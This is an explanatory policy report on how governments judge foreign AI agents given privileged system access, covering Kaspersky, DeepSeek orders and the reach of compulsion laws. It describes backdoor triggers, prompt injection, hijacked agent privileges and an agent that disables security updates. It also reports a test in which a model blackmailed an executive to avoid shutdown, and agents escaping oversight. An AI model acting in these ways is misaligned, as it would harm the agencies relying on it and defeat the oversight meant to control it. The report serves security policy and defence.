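# How states decide whether to trust foreign AI agents with privileged access

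## What privileged access gives a foreign AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, with little human intervention. Government offices use agents to draft documents and search records, and have begun to use them to run computer networks. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, develop the strongest models, so most governments that want a capable agent must get one from abroad. The supplier is the company that develops the agent or the model inside it. The home state is the state whose law binds the supplier, and the host state is the state whose systems the agent would work in.

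The hard decision for a host state is whether to grant a foreign AI agent privileged access, which is permission to read, change or administer systems in ways an ordinary user cannot. Before granting it, officials need to know what the agent could do with that access, who could command the agent, how much inspection and testing can establish, and whether the agent they are running is the one they tested.

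### An agent that patches a ministry's servers

Suppose a ministry runs four hundred servers and wants an agent to patch them, which means installing the fixes that software makers publish when someone finds a flaw. The agent is built around a model, which is stored as a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. These numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model responds to any text.

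A model on its own only produces text. An ordinary program, called scaffolding, turns that text into action. The program sends the model a goal ("keep the servers patched"), a list of available tools and the latest readings from the servers. The model replies with the name of a tool and a command, such as a query for the version of the web software on server 212. The program runs the command, appends the result and sends everything back to the model, repeating this loop until the job is done. The agent also has a memory, which stores notes from earlier sessions, and credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that make the servers accept its commands.

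Patching is privileged work by the usual definition. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *privileged user* as someone "authorized (and therefore, trusted) to perform security-relevant functions" that ordinary users may not perform. NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024), a security standard for organisations that hold sensitive federal data, lists patching among those functions, along with creating accounts, changing system settings and managing cryptographic keys.

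The ministry can only partly restrict the agent's rights. Software that an administrator installs can run with an administrator's rights, so anyone allowed to install software on a server can make that server do nearly anything. The agent also has to read a lot of information, including which servers lack which fixes, which would be very useful to an attacker.

The US Army is seeking to buy AI agents that adjust firewalls and patch vulnerabilities on their own. Its Project Griffin, described in SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026), also calls for an automatic audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function.

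The ministry can get its model in several forms. A hosted model runs on the supplier's or a cloud company's servers, and the ministry's scaffolding reaches it over a network. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run on their own computers. A developer makes a derived model by training a foreign model further, or by training another model on its outputs. For example, a domestic firm might download a foreign open-weight model, train it on the ministry's language and paperwork, and sell the result under a domestic brand.

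### What five governments advise, and what the Pentagon does

On 30 April 2026 cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The American co-authors were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA). The agencies sort the risks of agents into five kinds:

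- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more rights than its task needs. One break-in then does more damage, as the NSA (2026) warned when it announced the guidance.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as a system that checks an agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways nobody expected, or that other people manipulate.
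- Structural risks arise because agents, tools and data sources depend on one another, so that one failure spreads.
- Accountability risks arise because a long chain of automated steps makes it hard to find out what caused an action.

The agencies illustrate privilege risk with an imaginary procurement agent. An organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's rights, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments without having to break into the financial system itself. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy". The logs look normal because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent.

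Another scenario closely resembles the ministry's case. An "update agent" has broad write access so that it can install patches. An employee without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch on every machine and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. To prevent this particular misuse, the agencies advise denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a human approves it.

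Their stricter general advice is that organisations should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a plain reading, the ministry could not deploy its patching agent, whoever built it.

Practice looks different, including inside the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that AI models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks and that GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI, has more than 1.3 million users. The agents that staff build on the portal operate one security level below those networks, on the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

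The figures have since grown. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, quotes a senior official's count of 1.7 million users out of 3 million personnel, with about half a million of those users turning to generative AI nearly every day. Staff had built 100,000 agents by the spring, and the department plans to spread the most advanced models across its secret and top-secret networks. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in a single week than in that running total, so the officials must have been counting different things.

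Most of this is people using chatbots for office work, so it is weak evidence about privileged access. Army Cyber Command provides better evidence. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes agents that train in an isolated test environment and then work inside the Army's part of the defence network, where human operators check what they do. The command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said it treats each agent "just like a human operator" and loosens the limits as the agent improves. He also said that none of the agents had strayed.

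The Army has a reason to go beyond the guidance, since attackers also use AI and some attacks move faster than human analysts can respond. Project Griffin exists because of these faster attacks. Leaving a server unpatched for a week until a human can fix it is also a risk. Still, an Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) acknowledged that using agents carries its own risk: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

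The models on GenAI.mil (Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT) all come from American companies, so the home state and the host state are the same. Few other governments can rely only on domestic models in this way.

### Six ways the agent can harm its host

The most obvious harm is that data reaches the supplier's home state. An agent that runs on a hosted model sends text to the supplier's servers at every step. For the patching agent, that text includes configuration files, error messages and the list of missing fixes. The home state might obtain it by legal demand or by spying on the supplier, even if the agent works as intended.

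The home state might also order the supplier to give one customer an altered model, or to add an instruction that the ministry never sees. The United States decided in 2017 to remove the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software from federal agencies partly because it feared this kind of compulsion.

Somebody may also have trained a backdoor into the model, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model behave harmfully. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, explains in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that the trigger could be a phrase, a pattern or invisible code in an outside document. For the patching agent, it might be an odd string in a patch's release notes. The supplier, a rogue employee or a stranger who plants text in the training data could try to insert a backdoor. Once the trigger is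 in the weights, it needs no further contact with the agent's supplier to work.

An attacker can plant something harmful for less than it costs to train a model. FDD cites a security firm that checked ClawHub, a marketplace for add-on agent skills, and found 824 malicious or unauthorised skills among roughly 10,700.

An outsider can hijack the agent while it works, usually through prompt injection. The attacker writes instructions into an email, web page or document that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. The attacker needs no access to the ministry's network. FDD reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded the problem may be impossible to eliminate, because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data.

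The agent may also pursue aims that nobody intended. The five governments' agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) recounts a 2025 test in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email. Claude found emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it wrote him a blackmail threat. Most of the 16 models Anthropic tested in similar set-ups showed some tendency to blackmail.

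Pistillo and colleagues conclude from such tests that governments should treat AI models as insider risks, like employees who misuse legitimate access. The American definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so intent does not matter. Terry Childs, one of their human cases, is a good parallel for the patching agent. He was a network engineer with legitimate administrative access to San Francisco's fibre network, and he denied the city administrative control over parts of it. Existing insider programmes mostly define an insider as a person, so they may not cover models. The memorandum acknowledges that misbehaviour in a contrived test need not carry over to real use. But the worry no longer rests on such tests alone, because Lawrence, in the report on Army Cyber Command, also mentions recent incidents in which agents from leading AI companies escaped human oversight and hacked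 outside organisations.

The sixth harm is withdrawal of the service. In June 2026 a US government order suspended access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reported that this raised concern about Britain's reliance on American technology. Coșlea's *„Războiul AI a început deja* (2026) reported from Romania that Anthropic had announced it would abruptly disable its most advanced models for all users. The episode came up at the G7 summit days later, and Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) described it as a fear come true. A ministry whose agent stops overnight may no longer have the staff who used to patch its servers.

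How exposed the ministry is to each harm depends a good deal on the form in which it takes the model.

| Harm | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the ministry's computers | Derived model from a domestic firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data reaches the home state | Whatever the model reads goes to outside servers | Only if something on the ministry's network sends it out | Depends on where the firm runs the model |
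| Supplier ordered to act | Possible at any time | Only before the download, or through a later version | Only through the foreign original |
| Hidden trigger | Possible, and the ministry cannot examine the weights | Possible, and the trigger comes with the download | Further training may not remove it |
| Hijacking by an outsider | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Unintended aims | Possible | Possible | Possible |
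| Withdrawal | Can be immediate | Existing copies keep working, but new versions may stop | Existing copies keep working, but the firm may lose its source of new versions |

Hijacking and unintended aims appear in every column and would also appear in one for a purely domestic model, so a government that bans foreign agents still has both problems. Downloading the weights gives strong protection against withdrawal and leaks but none against a trigger already in the model.

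### Why an agent is unlike antivirus software or a telephone exchange

States have long vetted foreign products with deep access. Antivirus software runs with high privileges, sends data back to its maker and updates itself constantly. A telephone exchange handles a country's calls, and its manufacturer may service it remotely. If access were the only problem, states could vet foreign AI agents with the methods they already use for these products.

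An agent is harder to inspect than an exchange or antivirus software because nobody writes out its behaviour. Programmers write an exchange's software as instructions, and an inspector with enough time can read them and trace what happens when a call arrives. Much the same is true of antivirus software. Many antivirus products now contain learned components, but these mostly score files as suspicious or harmless and do not compose new commands. An agent's supplier adjusts the model's weights during training until its outputs score well. The result is, as Graves puts it, a set of numerical patterns that humans cannot normally read. An inspector can read the agent's scaffolding, but it does not determine which command comes next.

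Researchers have started to translate these patterns into ordinary language, and Graves describes an Anthropic method that does this for some of a model's internal activity. The results suggested that two Claude models recognized they were being tested more often than they said in their written answers. Inspectors of antivirus software never needed this kind of evidence. It is useful, but it falls far short of a readable listing of what the model will do.

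FDD argues that American federal security standards assume software only carries out predefined instructions. An agent violates this assumption even when nobody has tampered with it, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. Safe behavior in one run on the ministry's test server is therefore weak evidence that the agent will behave safely in the next.

New versions add to the risk because retraining can drastically change a model's conduct while the product keeps its name. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate near zero. That was an improvement, but a later change could make conduct worse. The supplier of a hosted model can make such a change without touching the ministry's systems.

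The comparison with human insiders partly favours the machine. Graves points out that officials can pause a model, copy it and test it thousands of times, which they can't do with an employee. But a hidden trigger, unlike a corrupt administrator, is present in every ministry that runs the model. Graves would have agencies recheck models periodically, as they reinvestigate staff with security clearances. The ministry would have to recheck the patching agent whenever the supplier changed the model, and to do that it would need to know about the change.

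## Working out who could turn the agent against the host state

A host state must first establish who could command the agent and how. For the ministry with four hundred servers, the obvious candidate is the supplier's home state, which could order the supplier to hand over what the agent has read or to change what the agent does. But several companies may stand between the model and the ministry, and each has a home state. Microsoft told a French parliamentary hearing that its cloud offers more than 11,000 AI models, including those of the French developer Mistral (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). A ministry that rents a French model there depends on a French company for the model and an American company for the computers, so American law can still apply to its data.

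A command also needs a channel, such as the supplier's stored records, its updates or its engineers' maintenance access. Officials can find most of these channels in the contract and the network diagram before they test anything, but not a hidden trigger, because it is already in the model's weights.

### How the United States judged Kaspersky

The US Commerce Department considered these questions for antivirus software. On 20 June 2024 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from providing antivirus and cybersecurity products to anyone in the United States. Federal agencies were already under orders not to use them, and Kaspersky had challenged those orders in court and lost (SiliconANGLE 2024). The 2024 prohibition was the first final one under a 2019 executive order on technology supply chains, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition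 Under the ICTS Rule* (2024).

In its *Final Determination* (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security considered whether the software could be used "strategically to cause harm to the United States", not how well it caught viruses.

Commerce first considered Russia's jurisdiction over Kaspersky. A Russian company holds Kaspersky's intellectual property, and the founder, chief executive and majority owner, Eugene Kaspersky, is a Russian national who lives in Russia. Russian law requires companies to help the FSB, the state security service, and Kaspersky did not dispute that this applied to it. The company offered to change how its American business was run and staffed. Commerce replied that this would do little while that business stayed tied to the foreign one, because employees in Russia could still access its systems remotely.

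Next, Commerce looked at what the software could reach on a customer's device. Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can inspect any file. A Kaspersky feature also sends files to the company if they match threat indicators, which the company can change daily. Commerce feared that someone could write indicators to search for sensitive information.

Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia saw only aggregated data or data that identified nobody. Commerce rejected this because the limits were internal policies that managers could change at will, and engineers could bypass them by writing vulnerabilities into the source code. It also noted that the company's licence terms listed device identifiers and locations among the data it collected. Kaspersky proposed further technical measures, but Commerce judged none of them "completely effective", partly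 because the company designed its software largely outside the United States.

The remaining ground was Kaspersky's power to install malicious code or withhold the updates that let its software recognise new viruses. Kaspersky pointed to its safeguards against malicious code. Commerce objected that the company would not need to send any, because it could tell Russian hackers which devices to attack. It knew which devices ran which software, and its worldwide scanning made it one of the first to learn of new flaws. None of the proposed measures dealt with withheld updates.

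Commerce did not require proof that Kaspersky had misused its software, and the published determination cites no such case. Its evidence of hostile intent is about the Russian state, and includes the 2020 US charges against six Russian military intelligence officers over destructive malware. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted in The Moscow Times (2024), said Russia had shown the "capability and intent to exploit Russian companies". The decision does not seem to rest on secret proof, since Commerce says it used company documents, public sources and unclassified information from other agencies.

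### Kaspersky's reply

Kaspersky (2024) responded the next day that Commerce had based its decision on the "present geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns" and had not evaluated the products comprehensively. The company said it had proposed a system for a trusted third party to verify their security.

A month later, Kaspersky's *A shield of trust* described that proposal. Kaspersky would process local data under the control of people subject to local law, or the law of a close ally. An independent reviewer, reporting to the local regulator, would check what the company collected. The reviewer could also read each update before release, block it, and sign the approved version so nobody could alter it afterwards. The reviewer would get a copy of the company's build system to compile the source code and compare the result with the product customers received. This went well beyond the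 transparency centres where Kaspersky already let outsiders read its code.

Kaspersky says the US Commerce Department ignored its proposal. The department says it considered the company's measures individually and in combination, but outsiders cannot check its detailed reasons because they are in an appendix that it keeps confidential to protect business information.

The offer looks substantial. A reviewer with the power to block updates would make it much harder to send malicious code, and local processing would leave engineers in Russia with less data to pass on. But the reviewer could not release a virus update that headquarters had never sent, and a subtle flaw in the source code might get past even an honest reviewer. If mitigation must be completely effective, probably no supplier with this much access could meet the standard.

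### The same reasoning applied to an agent

Commerce's reasoning about Kaspersky applies closely to the patching agent. The agent reads the list of missing fixes, which shows which machines are vulnerable, and Commerce feared Kaspersky having that kind of information. It installs code as part of its ordinary work. It could also leave a fix off server 212 and report that the installation had failed. If the host state regarded the supplier's home state as hostile, it would by this reasoning exclude the agent before anyone had tested the model.

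The order also covered software that Kaspersky had only partly made, including products other companies sold under their own brands. Commerce thought rebranding increased the risk, because users were less likely to know where the code came from. An equivalent rule for AI would cover a domestic firm's agent built on foreign weights. The comparison is imperfect, though, because antivirus software needs constant updates from its developer, while downloaded weights keep working without them.

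The US Commerce Department exempted Kaspersky's threat reports, training and consulting when they were purely informational. By the same logic, the ministry might let a foreign model explain a patch but have its own administrator install it.

The table extends the earlier comparison of harms by splitting hosted models according to where their servers are. "Hosted in the host state" means the foreign supplier, or its subsidiary, runs servers there. The last column assumes the domestic firm runs the derived model on computers that it or the ministry controls.

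| Harm | Hosted abroad | Hosted in the host state | Open weights run locally | Domestic product on a derived model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data reaches the home state | Remains | Remains if the parent company can reach the data | Removed if the ministry blocks outgoing connections | Removed if the firm blocks outgoing connections |
| Supplier ordered to act | Remains | Remains, through updates and maintenance | Removed for the installed copy, but returns with new versions | Removed for the installed copy, but returns if the firm adopts a new foreign version |
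| Hidden trigger | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains, and the domestic brand may hide the model's origin |
| Hijacking by an outsider | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Unintended aims | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Withdrawal | Remains | Remains, though the servers may run for a time | Removed for existing copies | Removed for existing copies |

Moving the servers into the host state reduces the risk very little if the supplier still runs them. It reduces the risk more if a separate local company runs them instead. France has two such services, described in the Assemblée nationale hearing. S3NS runs Google's cloud technology under the control of the French defence company Thales, and Google has a non-voting observer's seat. Bleu, created by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's technology, and Microsoft holds no stake in it. These arrangements are close to the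 separation that Commerce found missing from Kaspersky's offer.

A local operator still depends on the foreign technology. A French Senate inquiry, summarised in *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*, concluded that Bleu was not a viable solution, partly because the American supplier could cut off access.

Running open weights on the ministry's own computers closes the most channels, but the ministry then needs the hardware and staff to do this. With a derived model, the domestic firm can do that work. The firm could then misuse the agent, although it would be answerable to the host state's courts.

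### What home states can compel

Russian law can require companies to do more than hand over files. The US Commerce Department cites a 2017 report by the legal scholar Peter Maggs, who advised the Department of Homeland Security that companies such as Kaspersky may have to assist FSB operations. This could include installing FSB equipment that extracts information from computers.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is vaguer. Article 7 obliges citizens and companies to support, assist and cooperate with the intelligence services, in accordance with the law, and to keep their secrets. Article 10 directs the services to use whatever means their work requires, inside and outside the country. Richard (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, cites an earlier Senate inquiry into TikTok that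 found reason to fear that, under the two articles together, Chinese companies would pass foreigners' data to the services. That fear rests on an inference, because article 10 is addressed to the services and neither article lists what a company must do. But a duty to "assist" could cover altering a model as well as copying files.

Two American laws matter most to European governments. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel a provider to hand over data it controls, wherever that data is stored. It also covers foreign companies that an American firm controls. A judge must first approve the demand and have reasonable grounds to think the data will be evidence of a crime. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is used to collect intelligence on foreigners outside the United States. It requires no individual warrant, as Latombe (2026) explains in *Proposition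 de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the National Assembly. A court that sits in private certifies the general conditions once a year, according to the Universität zu Köln's *Rechtsgutachten zur US-Rechtslage*, a legal opinion for the German interior ministry.

A foreign ministry or tax office should worry more about Section 702 than about the CLOUD Act, because government files are an ordinary target of intelligence work and no crime need be involved. The Cologne opinion found that American authorities have far-reaching access even to data in European data centres, as heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reported. Congress had pushed back Section 702's expiry to at least April 2026, according to Solutions Magazine's *Even when stored in data centers in Europe, our information remains accessible*. It was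 debating the law again in May.

Both American laws cover data collection, so they are mainly relevant to leaks to the home state. Washington also has other ways to command a supplier, as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.

European governments also compel companies to hand over data. Microsoft's French president, Corine de Bilbao, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that a 2023 EU regulation lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce electronic evidence, wherever the data is. Almost any supplier a ministry could choose is therefore subject to some law of this kind. These laws differ in whether a judge must approve each demand, whether the company can contest it, and how much stays secret. De Bilbao said Microsoft had challenged a FISA order in an American federal court and won. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, described Kaspersky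 as bound to comply with any request from the Russian government.

### Whether American suppliers would pass

If exposure to a home state's law disqualifies a supplier, European governments should apparently reject American suppliers too. Microsoft has come close to conceding that it is exposed in this way. On 10 June 2025 the French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to foreign authorities without French consent. The Senate records his answer as "No, I cannot guarantee that." ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes a further admission from the hearing: "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

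PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* also reports Microsoft's defence. The company's contracts commit it to resisting unfounded requests and, since January 2025, to keeping European customers' data inside the EU. Carniaux said no European company had been affected in recent years.

Deputies in the National Assembly tried again on 13 May 2026, asking representatives of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, who were under oath, whether a company would have to hand over French data once a judge had upheld the demand and every appeal had failed. Google's representative said that the company obeys judges wherever it operates. Amazon's representative called the question hypothetical, because Amazon had never given the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. De Bilbao said that Microsoft had never disclosed data from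 a European public administration, though there had been one case in three years involving a private company. That case is hard to reconcile with Carniaux's answer unless it came after his testimony or concerned a company outside Europe. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, interpreted the failure to answer yes or no as a yes.

These records are evidence in the suppliers' favour and are more specific than anything Commerce published about misuse by Kaspersky, but secrecy limits what they can prove. Google said American law allows it to publish the number of FISA requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, asked how other companies could give exact counts when some demands are secret. Amazon's representative maintained that Amazon's reports include secret demands.

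The companies also rely on encryption. Microsoft says it cannot hand over readable data when the customer alone holds the keys. Richard reports that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, considers encryption insufficient, partly because customers usually keep the keys in the cloud too. Encrypting stored files also does not protect them while an agent is using them, because the model has to work on readable text. Microsoft and Google also sell versions of their AI services that run without any outside connection, which are a better option for a ministry than relying on encryption.

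So American suppliers are exposed to home-state law, as Kaspersky was, but Commerce's test applies only to countries that the United States has designated as foreign adversaries, such as Russia. Other host states have to judge for themselves which home states would use their powers against them. For France, the risk from Washington is plainly lower than the risk from Moscow, though it is not zero.

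France does not ban American suppliers, but it requires especially sensitive state data to be hosted where non-European law cannot reach it. According to Latombe, the decree needed to bring the statutory version of this requirement fully into effect was still missing in February 2026. A Senate bill would have extended the requirement to all public data held in the cloud. The law committee limited it to sensitive data because, as Richard explains, procurement law and World Trade Organization rules allow such restrictions only for an overriding public interest. Cost was also a concern, since cloud services with the French security certificate cost 25 to 40 per cent more than the same provider's uncertified ones.

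The EU's highest court has instead examined the home state's law. In 2015 and 2020 it struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. In the 2020 case it found American intelligence collection disproportionate and the remedies for Europeans inadequate. A replacement has been in force since 2023 and survived a first challenge in September 2025. Under this approach, a home state could improve its suppliers' standing by changing its law.

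### Judging by jurisdiction or by evidence

The best argument for judging by jurisdiction is that the home state may issue a secret order years after a product has passed its tests and inspections. A government that waits for proof of misuse may get it only after a breach. The argument is stronger for agents than it was for antivirus software, because Kaspersky's proposal relied on reviewers reading the code, and nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way.

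But a supplier can do almost nothing to pass a test based on jurisdiction, short of moving or selling the business, so it has less reason to open itself to inspection. Judging a home state's intentions is also political, and outsiders may struggle to tell a security decision from protection for domestic firms, which is what Kaspersky calls its own case. And jurisdiction doesn't show whether an agent will fall for a malicious email or disable updates to avoid a restart, so the test would approve a careless domestic supplier and reject a careful foreign one.

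How much the supplier's jurisdiction matters depends on whether the supplier still has access to the agent. If the supplier hosts the agent, jurisdiction should count most, because the supplier can replace the model at any time and earlier test results may not apply to the replacement. If the ministry has downloaded the weights and cut the agent off from outside networks, the home state can no longer send it orders through the supplier, and the main doubt is whether the weights already contain something harmful. Knowing the jurisdiction may then help identify who put it there, but only evidence about the model can help find it.

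Commerce wrote its Kaspersky decision for a product that stayed connected to its maker and received constant updates. A government that copied the decision unchanged could reject downloaded model weights because of those two channels, even after closing them. It could also approve a domestic model running on a foreign company's cloud, where the channels are open, if it looked only at the developer's nationality.

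## Choosing between a ban, conditions and admission

A host state that distrusts a supplier's home state needs a legal power to act on that distrust. Some powers only let it keep an app off officials' phones, while others let it control what anyone in the country may buy. The powers also differ in who decides, what the decision-maker has to show, and whether a court can overturn the decision.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who decides | What the decision-maker must show | Where the supplier can appeal |
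| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device ban | Government staff, sometimes contractors | A head of government or senior official | Usually just a stated security concern | No special route |
| Exclusion or removal order (US) | Federal agencies and their contractors | One of three national security officials, after a council's recommendation | A supply chain risk, on evidence that may stay secret | Federal appeals court in Washington |
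| Designated-vendor direction (UK) | Telephone and internet companies | The Secretary of State | That the direction is necessary for national security and proportionate | Judicial review |
| Ban on all sales (US) | Everyone in the country | The Commerce Department | A link to a foreign adversary and an "undue or unacceptable" risk | Federal courts |
| Market regulation (EU) | Suppliers of AI in the EU, foreign or domestic | The European Commission | A breach of the duties in the AI Act | EU courts |

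### Device bans

Governments first responded with device bans when the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular in early 2025. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes one American state's order barring employees from using DeepSeek on state devices and barring everyone from using it over the state's wireless networks. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers that February over concerns about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

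A device ban is quick to impose because the government is mostly giving orders to its own staff. It works well enough against a phone app, but it would do little about the ministry's patching agent, which runs on a server and could reach a DeepSeek model through an American cloud company without anyone installing DeepSeek's app.

Australia went further on 4 February 2025, when the head of its Department of Home Affairs directed federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems as well as devices. She had determined that the security risk was unacceptable but published no technical findings about the model.

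A legislature can also ban a product by statute without anyone having to prove anything about it. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* summarises a US Senate bill that would give the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing the software. The bill covers DeepSeek's application and any successor from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns. That wording would probably not cover an American firm's agent built on DeepSeek's weights.

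### How an American exclusion order comes about

An exclusion order bars the purchase of a named supplier's products, and a removal order requires agencies to remove those already installed. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 authorizes the US government to issue both. The Act grew out of the government's 2017 order against Kaspersky, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025).

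The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose members come from agencies that handle procurement, intelligence, law enforcement and technical standards. The procedure, set out in eCFR's *General Regulations* (2021), begins when a council member, an agency head or a credible outsider raises a concern about a supplier. The council then weighs factors including the product's access to data and system privileges, the supplier's ties to a foreign government, the laws of the countries where it operates, and whether the product sends data abroad. The council also considers whether the supplier or the government could reduce the risk. It may not recommend an order solely because a supplier is foreign-owned.

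If the council recommends an order, it must summarise any significant evidence against its view and explain why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The supplier receives a notice and has 30 days to object. The council can withdraw its recommendation if the supplier has done enough to lower the risk.

One of three officials makes the final decision. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, and the Secretary of Defense for the Pentagon and most national security systems. The Director of National Intelligence decides for the intelligence agencies and the systems that handle their most sensitive material. Each must review existing orders at least once a year and can narrow an order but not widen it.

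A supplier has 60 days to challenge an order by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. This is the only recourse under the council's rules, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The judges work from a limited record, mainly the recommendation, the supplier's objections, the order and whatever the deciding official relied on.

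This procedure is more careful than a device ban, and the council must consider several of the factors that matter in judging an agent. But the regulations set no threshold of proof, such as "more likely than not". The supplier sees the evidence only as far as national security allows, and the council does not publish its recommendations.

### The order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security used this procedure against DeepSeek in Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. The news site Bot Mutiny printed long extracts from the order in *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order carries a release date of 24 July 2026, but the department did not publish it until 20 October, about three months later. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the letter from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin that ordered the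 exclusion to 26 June, which would make the delay nearly four months.

Mullin acted on the council's recommendation and what the notice calls "affiliated evidence". Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. They must also remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on them, or ask for an exception.

The stated reasons mostly concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, whose law gives the intelligence services broad access to private companies' systems. People who open an account on DeepSeek's own service give it personal information, and the service may track them. Anything officials type into a prompt may reach the Chinese government. Mullin also wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

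The published evidence applies much more to the hosted service than to the open-weight model. According to Bot Mutiny, the footnotes include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a report by a House of Representatives committee and a security firm's analysis of the iPhone app. The privacy policy covers what DeepSeek collects from visitors to its own service. It has no bearing on weights that run on an agency's server with no outside connection, and neither do flaws in a phone app. For those weights, the only stated ground left is that a model may contain something harmful, which is true of any model. Johnson similarly notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

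The council may have better evidence in its unpublished file. Outsiders can't tell.

The order leaves out national security systems and the systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Those are the responsibility of the other two officials, so the omission doesn't mean Homeland Security thought DeepSeek was safer there. TechCrunch, as cited by Bot Mutiny, reported that a law passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

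The timing is harder to make sense of. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. Counted from 24 July, that window closed on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Agencies presumably had the order by then, but contractors who supplied them may not have known about it. (Johnson describes the rule differently, as a duty to apply 60 days in advance, but the order's quoted wording is "within 60 days".)

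The order requires agencies to remove the products "immediately" but sets no deadline for finishing. Some period of continued use seems inevitable, because an agency whose help desk depends on a DeepSeek-based tool can't replace it the same day. The order also describes what agencies are "encouraged" to do in the meantime, such as watching network traffic and logging unusual activity.

China's foreign ministry objected the day the notice appeared. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said China opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and the politicising of trade and technology, and would protect its companies' legitimate rights. DeepSeek did not immediately comment, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). In the remarks Chan quotes, Mao addressed the motive for the order but not DeepSeek's servers or Chinese intelligence law.

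### Finding products built on DeepSeek

The order's extension to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" is its hardest part to interpret. Without such an extension, a supplier could evade the order by renaming DeepSeek's model. But DeepSeek gives its weights away, and other companies can use them in many ways. The extracts of the order do not define "implementation", and the further a product is from DeepSeek's original model, the less clear it is whether the phrase still applies.

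| What the other company did | Is it covered? | Does data reach DeepSeek? | How a buyer could find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends prompts to DeepSeek's own service | Yes | Yes | Watch the network traffic |
| Runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers | Almost certainly | Not unless something sends it there | Ask the company, or compare the weights with DeepSeek's |
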